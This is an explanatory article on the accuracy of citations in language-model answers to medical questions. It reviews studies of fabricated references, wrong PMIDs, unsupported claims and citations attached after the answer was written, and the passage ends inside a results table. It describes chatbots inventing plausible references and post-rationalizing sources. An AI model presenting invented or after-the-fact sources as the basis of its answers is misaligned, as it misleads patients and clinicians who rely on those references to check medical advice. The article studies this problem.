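# Accuracy of citations and references in language model medical answers

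## How a language model comes to cite a source, and how a citation can fail

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and both patients and clinicians ask them medical questions. The answers often include references, such as a numbered link after a sentence, a list of journal articles at the end, or sometimes the address of a hospital's advice page. A reference describes a work, usually by its authors, title, journal and year. A citation attaches that reference to a particular statement, implying that the work supports it.

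References matter more in medicine than in most subjects, because wrong advice can injure someone and guidance changes. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test around four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, three of which date from 2025 or 2026. A model whose training text stops earlier may repeat a target that doctors have since dropped. Most readers also cannot judge a medical claim unaided. A patient cannot tell a safe dose from a dangerous one by looking at it, and a doctor working outside her own specialty may not do much better. References are supposed to let doctors and patients verify an answer, as Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) argues. But van Dort and Heuss (2026) point out in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that checkable sources matter most to people who depend on AI for information, and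 those people often lack the expertise to assess the sources.

### Three routes to a reference

A language model can write a reference from memory, using only its parameters, the many numbers set during training that determine its output, without looking anything up. When someone asks for a source, the model continues the text with whatever is likely to come next, which after a medical claim is often something shaped like a journal citation. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that academic references follow rigid templates, which makes their form easy to imitate. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) stress that each field (author, title, journal, year, identifier) can be wrong independently of the others. The parts of an invented reference may all look familiar. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real venues paired with titles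 they never published, surnames from the right field combined into author lists that match no paper, and titles that come close to paraphrasing a real one.

Why would a program trained on real references produce false ones? A partial answer comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a mathematical paper about "arbitrary" facts, meaning facts that no rule lets anyone work out. What somebody had for lunch on Tuesday is one; a model has either met it in training or has not. Kalai and Vempala consider a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things turn out to be so, and prove that with high probability

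rate of invention ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − miscalibration − two correction terms, usually small.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many true facts the text omits. A well-calibrated model assigns some probability to statements absent from the text, and most of those statements are false. Kalai and Vempala argue that this result mostly does not apply to published papers, because authors, universities and indexes all repeat a paper's title, so few titles appear only once. They therefore see no statistical necessity for invented titles, and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store them all. The proof also assumes error-free training text and a model writing without a prompt, so it is best read as explaining one reason models invent facts rather than as a forecast for any chatbot.

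References that a model produces from memory can also be right. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) finds that models reproduce the details of very heavily cited papers almost word for word. A model is therefore fairly likely to cite a landmark trial correctly, but not an obscure dosing study. Readers can't tell from the wording of a reference whether it is correct.

In a second design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up documents before the model writes. A search component, the retriever, uses the question to fetch documents from the web or from a collection such as PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical literature. The model then receives the text of those documents along with the question and uses both to write its answer. The answer can therefore draw on newer guidance without anyone retraining the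 model. Plain RAG does not produce citations. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, observe that designers must add a mechanism for it, commonly an instruction to put a marker after each claim naming the document behind it. The model still generates that marker as text, so it can write the wrong one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) documents that a model can make up a web address even when its input contains real search results.

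The model can also write the answer first, after which the system searches for documents that bear on each claim and attaches them. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, call this post-hoc citation, to distinguish it from generation-time citation, in which the model produces the text and citation markers together. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes systems that also use the documents they find to check the draft and rewrite whatever the documents don't support.

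Real products mix these designs. Some models start another search partway through an answer. *MedCite*, a medical system by Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), retrieves documents before writing and searches again afterwards to improve the citations. A reader usually cannot tell from the finished answer how a given reference got there.

### What a good citation has to do

A medical citation that deserves a reader's confidence meets five conditions:

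1. The cited work exists.
2. The reference leads to that work.
3. The work supports the claim.
4. The model drew the claim from the work.
5. The work is itself sound.

An invented example shows how each of them fails. The drug orbelamine and the papers, labels and decisions about it are all fictional. Suppose a chatbot tells a doctor, "In adults with severe kidney disease, the maximum dose of orbelamine is 20 mg a day," and suppose for now that this is true. Only the citation attached to this sentence will change from case to case.

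**Existence.** A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. For example, a chatbot might cite "Marrow and Teague, *Dose limits for orbelamine in renal impairment*, 2021", a made-up article attributed to a real, well-known kidney journal. Researchers define hallucinated citations differently, so two studies can report quite different rates from similar material. *CiteAudit* (2026) counts a citation as hallucinated when no authoritative source matches all of its essential details (title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year), apart from minor formatting slips. A genuine article listed under the wrong authors could meet that definition, even though a determined reader could find it. The problem predates AI. *GhostCite* notes that older studies of academic publishing found wrong names, wrong years and occasionally sources that never existed.

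**Location.** Now the chatbot correctly describes a real article on orbelamine but swaps two digits of its identifier, so the link opens a paper on hoof disease in horses. This is a misattributed reference, one whose identifier or link leads to a real work other than the one described. One of the two identifiers that medical references mostly rely on is the PMID, the number that the National Library of Medicine gives to each article in PubMed. The library assigns these numbers in sequence, according to the University of Zurich's *PMID (PubMed Identifier)*, and California State University, Long Beach's *What is PMID?* states that they never change and are never reused. Because the numbers are sequential, most of those in the range already belong to an article, so a made-up PMID will probably open a real paper on an unrelated subject.

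A DOI is a permanent identifier that publishers give to a document. It consists of a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, as in 10.1000/182. The DOI Foundation's *The Identifier* explains that a central service looks up the DOI and redirects the reader to the document's current location, so the DOI can stay the same when a publisher moves its website. A made-up DOI may well lead nowhere, which at least alerts the reader. Ordinary web addresses are less permanent, so a dead link may once have worked.

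A working link proves little. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) counts a web address as valid if the server returns a page with some text on it. This is a sensible first filter and easy to automate, but the hoof paper would pass it.

A source supports a claim, fully or partially, when it contains what is needed to establish all or part of that claim. The next citation has a working link to a real trial of orbelamine, but the trial tested doses up to 40 mg in adults with healthy kidneys and gives no evidence about the limit in kidney disease. If it had tested 20 mg in patients with severe kidney disease without establishing that they should take no more, it would have supported part of the sentence but not the word "maximum".

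Near misses of this kind are hard to catch because the cited page looks relevant. In a real example from Stanford HAI's article, a chatbot recommended a starting energy of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. The source it cited discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use lower energies.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading the source, and doctors' time is expensive, so researchers often use a language model, called a judge model, instead. Wu and colleagues had their judge compare every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, and counted a statement as supported if any one source supported it. Zhang and colleagues are stricter about placement. Their judge receives only the question, one sentence and the quotations attached to that sentence, and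 rates the sentence as fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. Wang and colleagues score support as 1 for full, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. In all three studies, the judge only compares texts. It has no information about how the answer was written, and its verdict does not depend on the quality of the source.

A citation is faithful if the model actually drew the statement from the source it cites and did not add the source afterwards. Suppose the chatbot now cites the current orbelamine label, which lists exactly 20 mg for severe kidney disease. The link works and the label fully supports the statement, but the citation is unfaithful because the model produced "20 mg" from memory and a search tool found and attached the label a moment later. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a faithful citation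 as one where the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then picks out a document that agrees. In its example, a model states from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It might then cite a page that says so, or a page on Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

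A post-rationalized citation can be identical to a faithful one, so readers cannot tell them apart from the text alone. Wallat and colleagues regard sources added in a later step as unfaithful by design, and the same applies to RAG systems that write with documents in context but assign citations in a separate search. Even when a RAG system writes citation markers as it generates the answer, the model may not have relied on the retrieved documents. Whether references from memory can be faithful is disputed. Under the definition above they cannot, since the system retrieved nothing. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that citations from the model itself are arguably more faithful than retrieved ones, because the mechanism that produces them is part of the model.

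The label does list 20 mg, so this one sentence need not trouble a doctor. But its accurate citation is a weaker reason to trust the next one if the system looks for a supporting source only after settling on an answer. It may find support for a wrong answer too, because old web pages still list old doses. Van Dort and Heuss give a similar case, in which a system recalls a drug interaction from training and then attaches a document that happens to confirm it.

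**Soundness.** A citation can accurately report a source that is itself unreliable. For the final example, suppose regulators have found that orbelamine damages failing kidneys and have cut the limit to 10 mg. The chatbot retrieves a guideline from before the change, repeats its limit of 20 mg and cites it with a working link. The guideline supports the claim, but it is out of date. A source can also be unsound because the journal has retracted the article, or because the trial was too small or too badly run to settle anything.

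### Truth is a separate matter

The sentence about orbelamine was true in the first four cases, but each citation was defective. With the outdated guideline, the sentence is false, even though the reference is real, leads to the right document, supports the claim and was the model's source for it. Wallat and colleagues note more generally that a wrong answer may carry a correct citation when the cited document contains false information. So a study that finds fabricated references or good support for claims has not shown whether the medical advice was right.

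Each condition also needs its own test. A database search can show whether an article exists, and following the identifier shows whether it leads to that article. A reader or a judge model has to check whether the article supports the claim. Testing faithfulness requires evidence about how the system produced the text, such as whether the answer changes when someone removes or alters the cited document. To judge soundness, a person has to know the medical literature well enough to notice that the guideline giving 20 mg has been out of date since the regulators acted.

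## Whether the cited work exists and is the one the reference names

A reference is fabricated if no such work exists, and misattributed if its identifier or link leads to a different work. Checking for either takes patience but no medical training. The checker searches PubMed and Google Scholar for the title and authors, then opens the PMID, DOI or link and compares the article there with the one the reference describes.

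A reference can be both fabricated and misattributed. For example, a chatbot may invent a title and attach the PMID of an unrelated paper. A researcher who searches by title will record the reference as fabricated, while one who searches by PMID may well record it as misattributed. Published rates of fabrication therefore depend partly on how the researchers searched.

### Why an invented reference looks right

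In February 2023, three researchers asked ChatGPT 20 medical questions based on recent articles in four leading medical journals. After each answer, they asked ChatGPT whether it had references. They had planned to have experts rate how relevant the references were, but they couldn't find the first six articles, so they checked whether each work existed instead. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had fabricated 41 of the 59 references they checked (69%).

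Little in the 59 references showed that 41 of them were fabricated. All the titles suited the questions, and 56 references named either authors who had published on a related topic or a recognized organization. Of the fabricated references, 29 named a known journal, website or manuscript archive and gave a consistent year, volume and page range, but those pages belonged to an unrelated article. When asked about haloperidol, an antipsychotic, for delirious patients in intensive care, ChatGPT cited a randomized, placebo-controlled trial whose title fitted the question almost perfectly, though no article with that title existed.

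Language models continue text with likely words, so they tend to produce this pattern. After a question about haloperidol and delirium, a likely author is someone who often writes about delirium, and a likely journal is one that publishes trials on the subject.

Recognizing the names in a reference does not confirm that the cited work exists. A specialist may even be easier to fool than a layperson, because she knows that the listed authors work on the subject and that the journal would publish them. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that invented references have also got past authors and editors into the published biomedical literature.

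### Real articles with the wrong details

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) examines the references in 30 short papers that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote for a general audience on April 12, 2023. The papers covered three themes (prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities) in each of ten medical fields, and each was written in a new chat. The prompt asked for at least three references to articles in Medline, the main component of PubMed, with a PMID for each. Two researchers independently searched Medline, Google Scholar and the Directory of Open Access Journals for every reference, and settled their differences by discussion.

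Of the 115 references ChatGPT produced, 54 (47%) were fabricated, 53 (46%) described real works but had at least one detail wrong, and only 8 (7%) were entirely correct. One reference to a real work gave the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, page numbers and PMID. On average, 4.3 of the seven details in a reference were wrong.

The PMID was wrong in 107 of the 115 references (93%), far more often than the volume (64%), the page numbers (64%) or the year (60%). The same number of references were not entirely correct, so every real article with a faulty reference had a wrong PMID. The two researchers found 61 of the 115 works by searching, but a reader who relied on the PMIDs would have found only eight.

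Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT handled numbers worse than words, and suggest that its references might have scored better if they had not asked for PMIDs. This seems likely, because a model can predict some of the words in a title from the article's subject. The digits of a PMID are unrelated to the article's content, so a model can't produce them reliably unless it has memorized them.

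The fabrication rate also varied by theme: it was 66% in the papers on healthcare disparities, 36% in those on prevention and 34% in those on recent advances. Among medical fields it ranged from 10% in immunology to 75% in pulmonology, but each field had only three short papers and 9 to 14 references, too few to conclude that ChatGPT fabricates fewer references in immunology.

Human authors also make mistakes in references. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier studies that found inaccuracies in 4% to 48% of citations in the peer-reviewed literature. When a chatbot gives a wrong page number, a reader can usually still find the work. The references to the 54 works that nobody could find are more serious, because no correction would make them usable.

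### Scoring a reference item by item

Sorting references into fabricated, inaccurate and correct puts a misspelled name in the same group as a reference with six wrong details. Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, tried to measure how wrong each reference was instead. They chose seven items to score after consulting librarians and physicians about which details matter. An error in the title, journal, authors or DOI adds two points to a reference's score. An error in the publication date or web link adds one point, and so does irrelevance, which they define as the absence of the prompt's keywords from the title, abstract and keyword list. Scores range from 0 (no errors) to 11.

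They gave each of six chatbots ten medical prompts and asked for ten references per prompt. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, produced none. Bing gave 70 references, Perplexity gave 95, and the other three gave all 100. The table shows how many references had an error in each item.

| Item | Points | ChatGPT 3.5 (100 references) | Bing (70) | Perplexity (95) | Elicit (100) | SciSpace (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
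| Title | 2 | 82 | 46 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Journal | 2 | 83 | 49 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Authors | 2 | 89 | 65 | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| DOI | 2 | 89 | 53 | 73 | 4 | 8 |
| Publication date | 1 | 88 | 61 | 48 | 40 | 0 |
| Web link | 1 | 84 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 3 |
| Relevance | 1 | 77 | 50 | 63 | 58 | 60 |
| Median score | | 11 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Elicit and SciSpace, which are tools for searching research literature, got no titles, journals or author lists wrong, probably because they copied these details from database records. Their median score of 1 comes mostly from the relevance item, which doesn't measure whether a work exists. Bing gave fewer references than ChatGPT, so comparing their raw error counts overstates Bing's advantage. Per reference, Bing still did better on six of the seven items. For example, 66% of its references had a wrong title, against 82% of ChatGPT's. The exception was authors, which were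 wrong in 65 of Bing's 70 references.

The score treats missing and false details alike, which limits its use for measuring how often chatbots invent works. A reference to a real trial that leaves out the DOI, the last author and the web link scores 5 out of 11, yet anyone could find the trial by typing its title into PubMed. A false DOI adds the same two points as a missing one, even though it may send the reader to the wrong paper instead of just making her search. A high score therefore means that a reference is bad, but not necessarily that the work is invented. Still, a median of 11, with nearly every item wrong, makes it unlikely that many of the works are real.

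The scoring also assumes that the prompt specifies which details the chatbot should supply. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* adapts it for prompts that don't. The adapted version drops the weights and adds one point for each error in the title, authors, journal, year or DOI.

A larger audit, published in BMJ Open in 2026, tested five free chatbots in February 2025 with 250 prompts designed to provoke errors. The auditors judged 49.6% of the answers problematic. The median completeness of the references was 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. Ordinary questions would probably produce fewer problems, and the versions tested are now well over a year old. The completeness score also doesn't measure whether the cited articles exist, since a chatbot can cite a real article incompletely or an invented one in full.

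### What happens when the user demands PubMed numbers

A user might try to prevent invented references by asking for an identifier with every claim. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Med-V1*. They took the first 40 questions from MedAESQA, a set of medical questions with expert answers, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer each one under seven instructions about references. Five instructions asked for a standard reference style (NLM, AMA, Vancouver, APA or MLA), and the other two asked for only a PMID or only a DOI. The models answered from memory, with no search step.

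Jin and colleagues used GPT-5 to extract each claim and its citation from the answers. PubMed's citation matcher then looked for the article that best fitted each written reference, and a separate service converted DOIs into PMIDs. If neither route led to a PubMed article, they counted the citation as fabricated. Otherwise, Med-V1, a small model they had trained to compare claims with sources, judged whether the article's title and abstract at least partly supported the claim.

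Between 61.4% and 83.3% of citations in NLM, AMA and Vancouver style mapped to a PubMed article, compared with 44.6% to 50.4% in APA and MLA style. Most of the DOIs were invalid. But when the models had to give PMIDs, every citation mapped to an article.

We can learn almost nothing about the models from that perfect rate, because PubMed numbers its articles sequentially and even a guessed PMID will probably open a real one. The articles the models cited had little to do with the claims. Med-V1 found no support for 96.3% of GPT-4o's PMID citations and 85.7% of GPT-5's. In one case, GPT-5 made a claim about emollients (creams for dry skin) and gave the PMID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

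To find the share of all citations that lead to a supporting article, one multiplies two rates:

share that can be used = share that map × share of mapped citations that support the claim.

About one PMID citation in 27 from GPT-4o led to an article that supported the claim (1.00 × (1 − 0.963) = 0.037). For GPT-5, it was about one in seven (1.00 × (1 − 0.857) = 0.143).

Jin and colleagues give only ranges for the written styles. The lowest mapping rate in any written style was 44.6%, and the lowest support rate among mapped citations was 44.2%. Even if both came from the same style, about 20% of its citations would pass both checks, which is higher than either model's rate with PMIDs. So although asking for PMIDs gave the best result on the existence check, it produced the smallest share of citations that a reader could use.

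The DOI results show the same lack of knowledge, since a guessed DOI usually maps to no article. Med-V1 found no support for 47.5% of GPT-5's mapped DOI citations, against more than 80% of GPT-4o's. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-5 had memorized more DOIs. GPT-5 showed no such gain on the written styles, where 44.9% to 53.0% of its mapped citations were unsupported, compared with 42.8% to 55.8% for GPT-4o.

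GPT-5 made 18.6 to 36.3 claims per answer, depending on the instruction, compared with 5.1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o and 10.3 for the human experts. At a similar error rate, a longer answer contains more bad citations for the reader to find.

Jin and colleagues count a bare PMID that leads to the wrong subject as a failure of support, not as a misattributed reference. They have hardly any other choice, because a bare number describes no work to compare with the article. If the model had also given a title, the mismatch would have been obvious without reading the claim. Asking for a title alongside the number therefore makes a false citation easier to catch, though it doesn't make the number more likely to be right.

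### Not found does not mean invented

Jin and colleagues count a reference as fabricated if it cannot be mapped to a PubMed article. This rule is practical for a large automated test, but it will sometimes be wrong because PubMed does not hold every book, official report, web page or journal that a good medical answer might cite. In the February 2023 test, 7 of the 18 real references were books or websites, and all 7 might have failed a search limited to PubMed articles.

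The gap between reference styles is another reason for doubt. The same models answered the same questions, yet many fewer citations mapped in APA and MLA style. The models may invent more citations in those styles, or PubMed's matcher may be worse at matching references arranged that way. The mapping rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The opposite error is also possible. The matcher returns a ranked list and Jin and colleagues kept the top result, so an invented reference may have been matched to a real article that it resembles. The citation would then pass as genuine, and Med-V1 would evaluate an article that the model never cited.

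Manual searches reduce both errors but still leave room for judgment. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counts a reference as hallucinated when the checkers cannot find a matching publication in PubMed or Google Scholar. This is a sensible working definition, but a failed search does not prove that a publication doesn't exist. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a comparison of answers about surgery for a birth defect of the penis, deliberately errs towards suspicion by classing every article its reviewers could not retrieve as fabricated. Its two reviewers agreed on about 81% of their classifications before resolving the rest.

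The hypospadias comparison also shows that a chatbot can have a low fabrication rate because its citations are vague. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none of its 40 citations, but the reviewers could fully verify only three. Another 34 mentioned guidelines in general terms, without details that would let a reader find a particular document. ChatGPT-4o gave such general mentions in 21 of 33 citations and fabricated five, while DeepSeek gave them in 20 of 39 and fabricated 13. The share of citations that a reader can trace to a specific work is therefore a safer measure. It was 8% for Gemini and 100% (47 of 47) for OpenEvidence, a medical tool that retrieves documents before answering.

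### Newer versions of ChatGPT

Two tests of more recent versions of ChatGPT suggest that better models have not solved the problem seen in 2023. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used clinical guidelines from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, 49.34% of the citations were fully correct. One medical student graded each response, marking each item only as right or wrong, so the other half includes everything from small typing errors to seriously wrong details. The study calls its figure an upper bound on reliability, because a citation can be correct in every detail and still be irrelevant to the recommendation.

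*Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* examines 45 references that ChatGPT-5.3 presented as PubMed articles on broken bones that pierce the skin. Eleven (24%) fully matched the PubMed record. Nineteen (42%) cited articles that exist but had clear errors, and 15 (33%) could not be verified as PubMed articles.

ChatGPT-5.3 also cited some works more than once, under different headings. When the researchers counted each source once, only four of the 36 (11%) had fully accurate references. The model had evidently cited a few articles correctly and then repeated them, which more than doubled its apparent accuracy. Any study that counts duplicate citations may overstate or understate a model's accuracy.

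These tests are small, and one output on one subject is weak evidence about a model that millions of people use. Repeating the same prompt can also produce different references, as *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study in intensive care for brain injury and disease, warns. Still, readers would expect far more than a quarter or a half of the references in a bibliography to be fully correct, and these models were much newer than ChatGPT-3.5.

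Tools also seem more likely to give untraceable references when users ask for longer lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested how well several tools found evidence on cardiology topics. With lists of up to ten references, no tool fabricated any, and the researchers could locate every article despite small errors. When they asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 produced ten references (17%) that they could not trace. Nine of these were on a broad, emerging topic for which they had requested 22 articles, and all ten came after the eleventh place in the list.

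A plausible explanation is that the model first lists the works it can find or remember well, then invents others in the same format to reach the 22 the prompt asked for. If so, a user can avoid some invented references by asking for fewer, or by allowing the model to stop when it has no more. But the result comes from a few topics in one specialty, and the long list was also the one on the difficult topic, so the study does not separate the effects of length and difficulty.

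### Web search changes the kind of error

According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of a medRxiv preprint, Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 narrative reviews on cardiology with web search on. They checked all 8,050 references against PubMed and found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

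Fabrication had almost disappeared, making up 0.6% of the errors, while 77% were misattributions in which a valid PMID led to an entirely different article. These percentages are shares of the faulty references, not of all 8,050. The overall rate of faulty references must lie between the lowest and highest of the three models' rates, so between about 930 and 2,380 references were faulty. This means that between 5 and 15 of the 8,050 references were fabricated and between 9% and 23% were misattributed.

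This is a very large change from 47% or 69% in early 2023, but the tests differ too much for a precise comparison. They used different models, subjects and definitions, and the 2023 models answered from memory. The 2026 study also tested review articles, which averaged about 30 references each, whereas an answer to a patient may need only a few. If errors become more common further down a list, as the untraceable references in ChatGPT-5's cardiology lists suggest, the rates for reviews could be higher than those for short answers. The 29% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a link in an ordinary chatbot answer is wrong.

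One likely reason a model that can search the web still gets PMIDs wrong is that search results often show an article's title and journal without its PubMed number. If the prompt or the usual format calls for a PMID, the model may write one from memory while taking the rest of the reference from the page it found. The reference then describes the article correctly but gives the wrong number. This would fit the errors that Shin and colleagues report, but the totals alone do not establish it.

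Yesil Science describes the change as a shift to citing real papers for claims they do not contain. The 77% figure describes wrong PMIDs, so it should not be read as a rate of unsupported claims. When a PMID opens the wrong article, a reader can often find the right one by searching for the title, provided the title is genuine. Searching does not fix a reference that leads to the right article if the claim is not in it.

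A quick check can now be falsely reassuring. An editor or reader who looks up each number will find a page, and an automated filter that only checks whether the PMID exists in PubMed will also pass the reference. Every PMID from GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the experiment by Jin and colleagues passed that test. The check has to compare the title and authors in the reference with those in the record. A computer can do this easily, and it would expose most errors of this kind without anyone reading the articles.

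Yesil Science also reports that the error rate did not differ significantly between topics with many publications and topics with few (P = 0.052), and concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors. That conclusion is too firm, because the result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for significance (P below 0.05) and leaves open a real difference between topics. There is also reason to expect a difference with models that answer from memory, because they reproduce heavily cited papers better than obscure ones. Web search may reduce that advantage without removing it.

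### A tool that starts from the medical literature

OpenEvidence has produced the most accurate references of any large test so far. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 standardized prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, but three abstracts had attribution errors. Most of the cited works were recent and came from high-impact journals, although the range of journals varied between specialties.

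If each citation has the same small chance *p* of being fabricated, independently of the others, the chance of finding no fabricated references among 4,979 is (1 − *p*)⁴⁹⁷⁹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 4,979, or 0.06%, so the result is hard to reconcile with a true rate much above one in 1,700. The citations are not actually independent, because an answer's references come from the same search and the same article may appear several times, so the true limit is somewhat higher. It is still far below the rates researchers have found in chatbots answering from memory.

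The result agrees with the hypospadias comparison, where all 47 citations were verifiable, and with the error-free titles and author lists from Elicit and SciSpace. A system that takes its references from stored records rarely needs to make up a title. The general models in the cardiology reviews could also search and rarely invented works, but they attached wrong PMIDs to many of their references.

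Lotan and colleagues studied whether OpenEvidence's references exist and what kind of works they are, but did not test whether those works support its clinical claims.

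## Whether the source supports the claim

A chatbot can name a real article and give its correct PMID, and the article may still contain nothing that backs the sentence.

A source supports a claim when it contains enough to establish that claim. Wu and colleagues borrow a similar test from earlier work, in which a source supports a statement if a human reviewer would agree, given the source, that the statement is true. The reviewer must judge from the source alone, so a doctor who recognizes a dose as correct must still fail the citation if the cited page doesn't mention that dose.

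How researchers count partial support can affect the results as much as which chatbot they test. Zhang and colleagues used one judge model to rate 645 cited sentences from Claude Opus 5. It rated 38.9% as fully supported and 99.5% as at least partially supported.

### Hard cases

Some claims have several parts, and a source may support only some of them. One statement in MedAESQA, the set of expert-annotated medical questions that Jin and colleagues used, lists four effective treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder: trauma-focused cognitive behavioral therapy, prolonged exposure therapy, eye movement desensitization and reprocessing, and stress management. The cited article covers the first and third but doesn't mention the others. MedAESQA labels the pair neutral, meaning the article doesn't settle the claim, while Med-V1 rated it partial agreement. Two annotators who reviewed the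 mismatch found Med-V1's rating defensible, and under the definition used here, the article partially supports the claim.

This statement scores 0 out of 1 if the source must support all of it, and 1 out of 1 if partial support is enough. Splitting it into one claim per treatment gives 2 out of 4, which is the most informative result.

A source may also concern the wrong patients, like the trial of orbelamine, the invented drug from earlier, in adults with healthy kidneys. Sometimes the cited sentence doesn't reveal the mismatch. Suppose a pregnant woman asks about her migraines and the chatbot replies, "Orbelamine relieves migraine," citing a trial that found this but excluded pregnant women. The trial supports the sentence as written, but it is a poor basis for her decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source is adequate for the user's context as a separate question.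 A judge who sees only the sentence and the source can't answer it, because the pregnancy is mentioned only in the woman's question.

Guidelines often attach conditions to their recommendations. Suppose a guideline recommends orbelamine for migraine only after two other drugs have failed, and a chatbot cites it for the claim that guidelines recommend orbelamine for migraine. The guideline supports that claim partially at most. A hasty checker may accept the citation because the drug and disease match, but a doctor needs the missing condition to prescribe correctly. Support is also partial at most when a chatbot changes a guideline's "may consider" to "should".

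A source can contain a claim almost word for word without establishing it. *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament*, a small study of answers about knee injuries, checked 25 PubMed articles that Gemini cited. Of these, 23 supported Gemini's statements and one did not. For the remaining article, Gemini presented the researchers' hypothesis about a surgical technique as a finding. According to the study, the article's results favored the hypothesis, so they may support the claim even though the sentence Gemini used does not.

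An article can support a claim even when its abstract doesn't. For example, a side effect may appear only in a table. A judge that reads only abstracts will miss it, and so will a reader who can't get past a paywall. Only 3% to 7% of the working links from the chatbots that Wu and colleagues tested led to sites that charge for access.

Finally, some statements, such as that the heart pumps blood, may not need a source at all. The definition of support doesn't settle which statements do, so each evaluation makes its own rule. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research agents, the judge's instructions require a citation for any concrete factual claim, number or comparison. They exempt introductions, transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of claims already cited, but not common knowledge. That strictness makes sense in medicine, because patients may not know what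 every doctor knows. It also lowers the scores of answers that explain the basics without citations.

### How SourceCheckup works

The best-known measurement of support in medical answers comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, which appeared in Nature Communications. They call their automated procedure SourceCheckup. The preprint that Wu and colleagues released in February 2024 tested five models on 1,200 questions, and it describes the procedure as follows:

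1. The researchers downloaded 400 pages from each of three websites: the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors, and Reddit's r/AskDocs, where members of the public ask medical questions. GPT-4 then wrote one question from each page. New questions reduce the risk that a model has already memorized the answers.
2. Each model answered every question in two or three sentences, with instructions to give web addresses for its sources.
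3. GPT-4 split each answer into separate medical facts that make sense on their own. For example, one sentence gave the share of people with a certain genetic variant who develop disease from iron overload, 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women. It became two statements, one for each sex.
4. A program downloaded the page behind each link, discarded links that returned no page, and removed everything but the text.
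5. GPT-4 compared each statement with each source in the same answer and decided whether the source confirmed it. An answer with three statements and two sources therefore required six comparisons.

Doctors checked samples of this work. One doctor found that all 100 questions in a sample could be answered from their pages. A doctor also confirmed that all 330 extracted statements came from the answers, although GPT-4 had missed six others. GPT-4's classifications of whether a source supported a statement matched the majority view of three doctors in 88% of 284 statement-source pairs.

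The verdicts yield two rates:

statement-level support rate = statements that at least one source supports ÷ all statements

response-level support rate = answers in which every statement has support ÷ all answers.

Wu and colleagues let any source in an answer count as support for a claim, because some chatbots put a link after each sentence and others list them all at the end. This rule is generous because it doesn't penalize a chatbot for putting a link after the wrong sentence or adding irrelevant links.

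The procedure is strict in other ways. GPT-4 checks one source at a time, so a statement fails if it needs two sources together to support it. The procedure also counts every medical fact, including common knowledge. The score measures only support, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, a system could score perfectly by copying text word for word from known sources.

### What it found

The published version covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, and some sources contradicted the answers that cited them. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support and nearly half of the answers lacked full support.

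The preprint's results for older models show a similar pattern. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how many answers would be fully supported if statements were supported independently of one another.

| Model (tested in early 2024) | Statements per answer | Statements with support | Answers with full support | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 6.2 | 69.4% | 54.3% | 10% |
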